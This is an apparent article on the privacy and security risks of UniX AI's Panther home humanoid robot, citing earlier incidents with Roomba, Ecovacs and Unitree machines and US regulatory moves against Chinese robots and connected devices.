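Panther has to see and hear what happens in a home to do housework, so it has colour and depth cameras and six microphones. Humanoid.Guide also lists Wi-Fi and 5G connections. Over time, a robot like this could record the layout of the house, the family's daily routine and the location of valuables. Knutsson (2026) wrote in *Home robot cooks, cleans and organizes your life* that such a robot "needs strong safeguards".

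Panther probably does much of its processing on the robot itself. Humanoid.Guide says that its onboard AI handles perception and movement without relying heavily on the cloud. This is plausible because UBTECH runs the U1's emotional AI model on a Rockchip RK3588, a far less powerful processor than the computer UniX AI describes. Panther should therefore be able to understand simple spoken instructions without sending them elsewhere.

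But a robot can process video locally and still upload a copy. UniX AI has a strong reason to want that copy, because its founder's plan depends on recordings from robots working for customers. In its April releases, the company did not say whether that plan includes family homes, where it stores recordings, how long it keeps them, or whether an owner can refuse.

It is equally unclear whether UniX AI staff can see through Panther's cameras. Fortune (2025) reported that 1X's operators can see through NEO's cameras while they help with a chore, and Rock-Torcivia counted this against NEO. Panther has an advantage here only if it works without remote operators and UniX AI's engineers have no other way to see through its cameras.

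The *AimMaster Privacy Policy* (2026) from Agibot, a larger Chinese rival, is more specific. It covers Agibot's platforms for remotely operating and deploying robots, and names the company responsible for personal data in each market, with separate entities for Singapore and Hong Kong. A policy doesn't guarantee compliance, but customers can use it to find out whom to complain to, and it gives regulators something to enforce. UniX AI may have an equivalent document for Panther, which buyers should read before bringing the robot into their homes.

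An owner could disconnect Panther from every network and ask it to wipe the worktops. If it can, the chore does not depend on the cloud or a remote operator. Turning off the home router would not be enough if the robot also has a working 5G connection. The test would not rule out the robot storing video and uploading it later, but the owner could keep it offline except for updates.

### Security flaws in other robots

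In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that photographs taken inside homes by test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had ended up in private social-media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. Contract workers had received the pictures to label them for training software. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, replied that the robots were special development models and that their users had agreed to share data.

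The company collected the images deliberately, and people who later handled them passed them on, so nobody had to break into a robot. This makes it the most relevant case for UniX AI.

Attackers have taken control of household robots too. In 2024 security researchers showed that they could access the cameras and microphones of several nearby robots made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. Later that year ABC News in Australia reported that strangers had taken over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted abuse at the owners through the machines' speakers. Ecovacs at first played down the risk in normal use, but later promised security updates.

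Humanoids have had similar problems. In September 2025 researchers published a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, that let a nearby attacker take full control. An infected robot could infect others within wireless range. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers. Another team found that the G1 regularly sent data about its condition to outside servers without notifying the user.

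These cases show that large robot makers have sold machines with serious weaknesses, and UniX AI is a much younger company. None of the cases involved UniX AI, however, and they do not show that Panther has the same flaws. An attacker could also do more with Panther than with a vacuum cleaner, because Panther's arms can together lift 12 kilograms and the company's robots have practised opening doors.

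A careful maker would pay outside researchers to try to hack the robot before it went on sale, publish a way to report flaws, and promise updates for a fixed number of years. It would also fit a physical switch that cuts off the cameras and microphones, although Panther could do very little without them. UniX AI mentions none of these measures in its two longer April releases.

### American measures against Chinese robots

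A Panther owner in the United States would also face a data privacy risk. American officials are concerned that Chinese companies could have to give data to their government, partly because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist with intelligence work. In April 2026, Knutsson's article on Panther linked to another Fox News story, headlined "US targets Chinese robots over security fears".

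In September 2025 the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. If it finds that they do, the president can impose tariffs or quotas under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. The investigation mainly concerned industrial machines, so it would not necessarily lead to a duty on household robots. Lawmakers have also proposed banning federal agencies, but not households, from buying Chinese humanoids.

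The government has gone further with other Chinese products. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese software in connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones to a list of equipment it considers a security risk, so new models cannot get the approval they need for sale. People could keep flying drones they already owned.

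Panther's Wi-Fi and 5G radios need the same kind of approval. If the commission treated Chinese humanoids as it treated drones, UniX AI could lose the American market for its next model even if no law mentioned robots. Existing owners would probably keep their Panthers, but parts and updates might be harder to get, and the robots' resale value could fall sharply.

A tariff would be less drastic. A 25 per cent duty on the full $115,000 would add $28,750. At 20 hours of use a week, that would raise the cost from $22 to about $28 an hour. A family that can spend $115,000 on a robot might well pay the difference.

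Chinese makers can fairly argue that a company's nationality is a poor guide to the quality of its security. Mornine passed a European cybersecurity assessment, and the Roomba photographs came from an American company's robots. UniX AI could make a similar case by having an independent laboratory examine Panther and by storing American customers' recordings in the United States, or not collecting them. In its April releases, the company promotes the American market to investors but doesn't mention trade restrictions or where customers' data would go.
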